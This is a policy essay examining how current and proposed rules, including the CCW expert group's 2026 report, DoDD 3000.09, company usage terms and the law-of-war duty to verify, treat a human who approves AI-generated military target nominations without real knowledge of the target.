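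## What current rules ask of the human approver

Armed forces could adopt any of these measures voluntarily. As of late November 2026, the rules that states are discussing for autonomous weapons would not require them to in the captain's case, because those rules don't cover software that leaves the decision to a person. The general law of war does cover her, and may already require her to do more than press a button.

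### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The CCW states gave a group of governmental experts three years, from 2024 to 2026, to draw up elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report is not a treaty and leaves open whether it should lead to one.

An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, describes such a weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". The adopted version covers what a system "is capable of". According to a United Nations transcript, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained on the last day that a system's intended purpose therefore makes no difference. He added that a weapon meets the definition if people choose only a class of targets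 and the weapon picks the individual ones, but not if people have chosen a specific group, such as a particular formation. The Pentagon draws much the same distinction between a tank formation and a model of tank.

The captain's software falls outside the definition because it cannot fire anything, and because her pressing the Approve button counts as human intervention between the selection of the lorry and the attack on it, even if she knows nothing about the lorry.

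Suppose engineers connected her software to a missile launcher and added a setting, like the Patriot's automatic mode, that let the launcher fire without approval. By the chair's explanation, the combined system would probably count as an autonomous weapon even while she approved each attack, because it could attack without her. Removing the setting would probably take it outside the definition again, although she would know no more about the lorry than before.

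A sentence in a July 2024 draft did address approvers like the captain, by extending the description to weapons that require "only nominal human input after activation". The NGO Article 36 welcomed the sentence in *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) as a way to prevent "loopholes". The sentence does not appear in the December 2025 draft. Even if it had been kept, a government could have argued that the captain's software is not a weapon, though that argument would have been harder to make about software connected to a launcher.

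### Judgment, control and automation bias

The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that people use autonomous weapons lawfully. It listed ways to exercise this control, such as limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and making sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time. Most of these are limits set before an attack. In June 2025, the chair had asked states whether control could be indirect and come before the weapon selects its target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

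Under the same draft, states should also take steps to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Reducing this bias would help a captain who ignores a plough in the picture, but not one who sees only a label and a score.

Several provisions became weaker on the way to the adopted report:

| Earlier wording | What changed by September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Testing and training should ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities and limits (December 2025) | States should ensure that people *can* understand a weapon's use and likely effects |
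| Weapons should be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable (July 2026) | Removed |
| States should have due regard for ethical considerations (December 2025) | Removed |
| States should take the rules into account in design and development as well as use (December 2025) | References to design and development removed |

The chair described the first change in the session on 3 September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He said that it is difficult to ensure that people understand something, so the text would ensure only that they can understand it. This makes a large difference to an approver, because an armed force could arguably meet the new wording by giving her a good technical manual that she has never had time to read.

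The other three are from Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), which blames Russia and the United States, among others, for insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. It still considers the report a sufficient basis for negotiations because the states affirmed that complying with international law requires human control and judgment.

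States disagree about what they affirmed. Türkiye said for the record that the references to control and human judgment create no legal standard beyond the existing law of war and do not require constant direct control of a weapon. The following week, Russia told a preparatory meeting that human control matters but that each state should decide what form it takes, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. If Russia is right, a state could choose a single button press as its form of control.

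Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, defends vague wording. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), written just before the final session, he argued that a shallow definition of human control would be worse than none, because states would build on it when they worked out the details. His concern is reasonable for a text that diplomats finish under a deadline, but vague wording leaves the details to the same governments whose approval procedures are in question.

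### The Review Conference of November 2026

The report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which ended early on 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on binding rules. The conference instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The conference president told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The group will recommend in 2028 whether the instrument should be binding.

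About 100 states wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, according to Khaama Press's summary of a Reuters report. The CCW works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks, whereas the American delegates had looked for a compromise, according to *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, Antena 3's Romanian summary of the newspaper's reporting.

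The ICRC said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Anews. It urged states to act on a resolution 163 of them had backed in a UN General Assembly committee in October. Austria had warned in September that another round of discussion would not settle the questions the expert group had left open.

A mandate to negotiate a treaty would not by itself have helped the captain. If negotiators had started from September's definition, they would have been writing rules for weapons that attack without an approver. The additions the ICRC requested also cover only those weapons. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. The ICRC wanted the second rule because other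 objects can change status. A civilian bus that carried troops in the morning may be carrying only civilians by the afternoon.

That rule would make mistakes about a target's current use less likely. It would help less with misidentified targets, since a rocket launcher is military by nature and the software would still label some grain lorries as launchers.

The expert group could widen its definition in the next two years, because the states adopted it without prejudice to future understandings. To cover the captain's case, it would have to include software that is not part of a weapon, or restore something like the 2024 sentence on nominal input.

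### Discussions that do cover decision support

A separate, broader UN process covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. Under General Assembly resolution 80/58, states and other participants met in Geneva in June 2026 for informal exchanges on AI in the military domain. They could raise proposals there but could not make them binding.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for the meeting, deals mainly with software like the captain's. It calls for a moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states have put safeguards in place. Two of those safeguards would rule out a nominal approver. The speed and scale of the work must stay within users' "cognitive capacities", and life-and-death decisions must not be "de facto automated".

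Of these proposals, the second comes closest to addressing the problem. It would apply to the captain because, although she formally decides, her approval doesn't change which lorries the missiles hit. But somebody would have to show that the decision was automated in practice, which requires figures on how often she approves correct and incorrect nominations.

The best-known political commitment on military AI is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the US government launched in 2023. It covers decision support as well as weapons. States that endorse it undertake to train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its limits and to reduce automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding. Human Rights Watch objects that such initiatives rely on abstract talk of "responsibility", which can obscure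 duties that states already have.

### The Pentagon's directive

Under DoDD 3000.09, the US directive of January 2023, the design of a weapon has only to allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment." The weapon would still comply with this rule if its operator could examine the evidence but never did.

Under a strict reading, a display with only a label, a score and an old picture could still violate the rule, because it arguably doesn't allow the captain to judge whether the lorry is a launcher. However, the directive does not cover her software, and "appropriate" has no fixed meaning that an inspector could apply.

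If the Pentagon built target-identification software into a missile battery, its directive on autonomous weapons would apply, but an operator's approval would probably lighten the requirements. The directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to find, prioritise and point out targets as long as the operator controls which ones to engage. Such a weapon generally doesn't need the special review by senior officials that many autonomous weapons must pass. Adding an Approve button could therefore move a system into the category with less scrutiny, whether or not the operator can judge if the software has identified a target correctly.

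The House committee's proposal to extend the directive to mission planning could close part of this gap, depending on what it required of the approver. In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, proposed that Congress adopt a more specific rule requiring at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon kills, with waivers for commanders and an exception for urgent defence. The group argues that without at least a few seconds, a supervisor can only rubber-stamp.

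Five seconds might give a supervisor time to stop an obvious malfunction, but it is a very weak test of whether approval is more than nominal. The Israeli officer who described spending about 20 seconds on each Lavender target took four times as long as the test requires. The same group's second proposal would help the captain more. It would require suppliers to document a system's training data, known failures and suitable uses before the Pentagon awarded a contract. A buyer could then have found out that nobody had tested the captain's software where launchers are rare.

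### Company terms and the Anthropic dispute

AI companies also set conditions on how armed forces may use their models. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described these as weapons that take people out of the loop entirely and automate the selection and engagement of targets. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that the Pentagon wanted the models' full capabilities and would not accept the company's limits. Anthropic sued the Trump administration in March.

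US forces were using Claude in Maven for the campaign against Iran during the dispute. This did not necessarily contradict Anthropic's terms, because people approved the strikes.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement reflected the principle of human responsibility for the use of force. The contract language OpenAI published bars the Pentagon from using its models to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. It also bars the models from taking over other high-stakes decisions that require a person's approval under the same rules.

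The first of these limits depends on rules outside the contract, and DoDD 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop. The second is closer to the captain's case because it protects the requirement that somebody approve, but it doesn't specify what that person has to know.

A ban on fully autonomous weapons can leave the number of wrong attacks unchanged. An armed force could comply with the company's terms by adding an officer who sees only the software's output and approves everything, and the weapon would hit the same wrong targets as before.

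The requirement still offers some protection. Even if the officer could not identify a single launcher, she could stop the weapon if it began nominating every vehicle on a motorway, and her pace would limit how many attacks took place in an hour.

Villar argues that armed forces turn to decision support partly to win public acceptance. People judge a military by whether it seems to try to avoid harming civilians, and an approver makes the process look careful. She calls the resulting legitimacy illusory. Her argument explains why an official might mention the human in the loop at a press conference. It explains less well why armed forces buy the software, since they also have far more sensor data than their analysts can read.

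### What the duty to verify may already require

The duty to verify targets applies to any attack, whatever software the attacker uses. Sari divides it into four tasks: gathering information about the target, assessing how reliable that information is, determining the target's legal status, and confirming that the object about to be attacked is the one already assessed. He points out that an attacker can know that rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether a particular vehicle is a launcher or an ice-cream van.

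By this standard, the captain has done little more than the third task. She knows that a launcher would be a military objective. She has gathered no information herself, cannot assess how reliable the label is, and relies on the software to identify this lorry. The US military's law of war manual lists checking the accuracy and reliability of information first among the feasible precautions, so her approval would be hard to defend even in a country that never ratified Additional Protocol I.

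She would argue that no further check was feasible with eleven more nominations waiting. Human Rights Watch, however, argues that an attacker cannot create time pressure and then use it as an excuse. If the colonel chose to generate twelve nominations at once so that his brigade could strike more targets, he could have chosen fewer. This reasoning is persuasive for a planned campaign, but not for a crew facing incoming missiles.

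It is less certain that the captain must do the checking herself. The ICRC says that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this to a machine. If the ICRC is right, her approval cannot satisfy the duty unless she, or somebody else involved in the decision, has grounds for it. Sari thinks that a machine may carry out parts of verification if people can predict how it will perform and account afterwards for what it did. On his view, a thoroughly tested classifier might satisfy much of the duty, and the captain's signature would add little in law.

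Both positions concern autonomous weapons, but they matter just as much for decision-support software. Sari based his condition on the draft's requirement that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, a provision the states removed in September. A government relying on his argument would have to meet that condition without the requirement in the text.

### Whether a weapons review would notice

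Article 36 of Additional Protocol I also obliges parties to review each new weapon, means or method of warfare and determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not bound by Article 36 but reviews weapons as a matter of policy.

A lawyer who reviewed only the captain's missile would find an ordinary guided weapon. To notice the problem, the lawyer would have to treat the nomination software, the screen and the approval procedure together as a method of warfare. There is a good case for this, because they determine whom the missile hits. The lawyer could then ask how often the software is wrong in farmland, what information the approver can open and how many nominations arrive in an hour.

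Even a careful review happens before the system goes into use. If the headquarters later doubles the queue or cuts the link to the analysts, the procedure in use is no longer the one that was approved, though the software is the same. The December draft would have had states review modifications that significantly affect how an autonomous weapon identifies or selects targets, but a staffing change at a headquarters would presumably not count. Human Rights Watch adds that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can test it, so the lawyers may lack the information they need.

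### The case for no new rule

Russia and the United States argue that existing law is enough, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint from March 2026. The law of war applies to every weapon, including those its authors did not foresee, and its duties fall on people and states. Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions and that autonomous weapons could make attacks less harmful. In den Bosch told Reuters that other states want new rules because a law that binds only people and states may leave nobody accountable for what a machine does.

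The argument for relying on existing law is stronger in the captain's case than in the case of autonomous weapons, because the duty to verify already covers her and the instrument under discussion in Geneva would not. A state that wanted to end nominal approval could start now by enforcing Article 57.

Existing law leaves the attacker to decide, at least at first, what was feasible, and outsiders rarely see enough to dispute that judgment, as the secrecy over Minab shows. A new rule could require armed forces to record what the approver saw and opened, a requirement that the duty to verify does not spell out.

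Governments can set requirements for human approvers without a treaty. Human Rights Watch suggests that each state set out in its own doctrine how it will continue to protect civilians when it uses AI. A government that considers existing law sufficient could publish what its officers must check before they approve a target nomination, and what they should do when they cannot check it.
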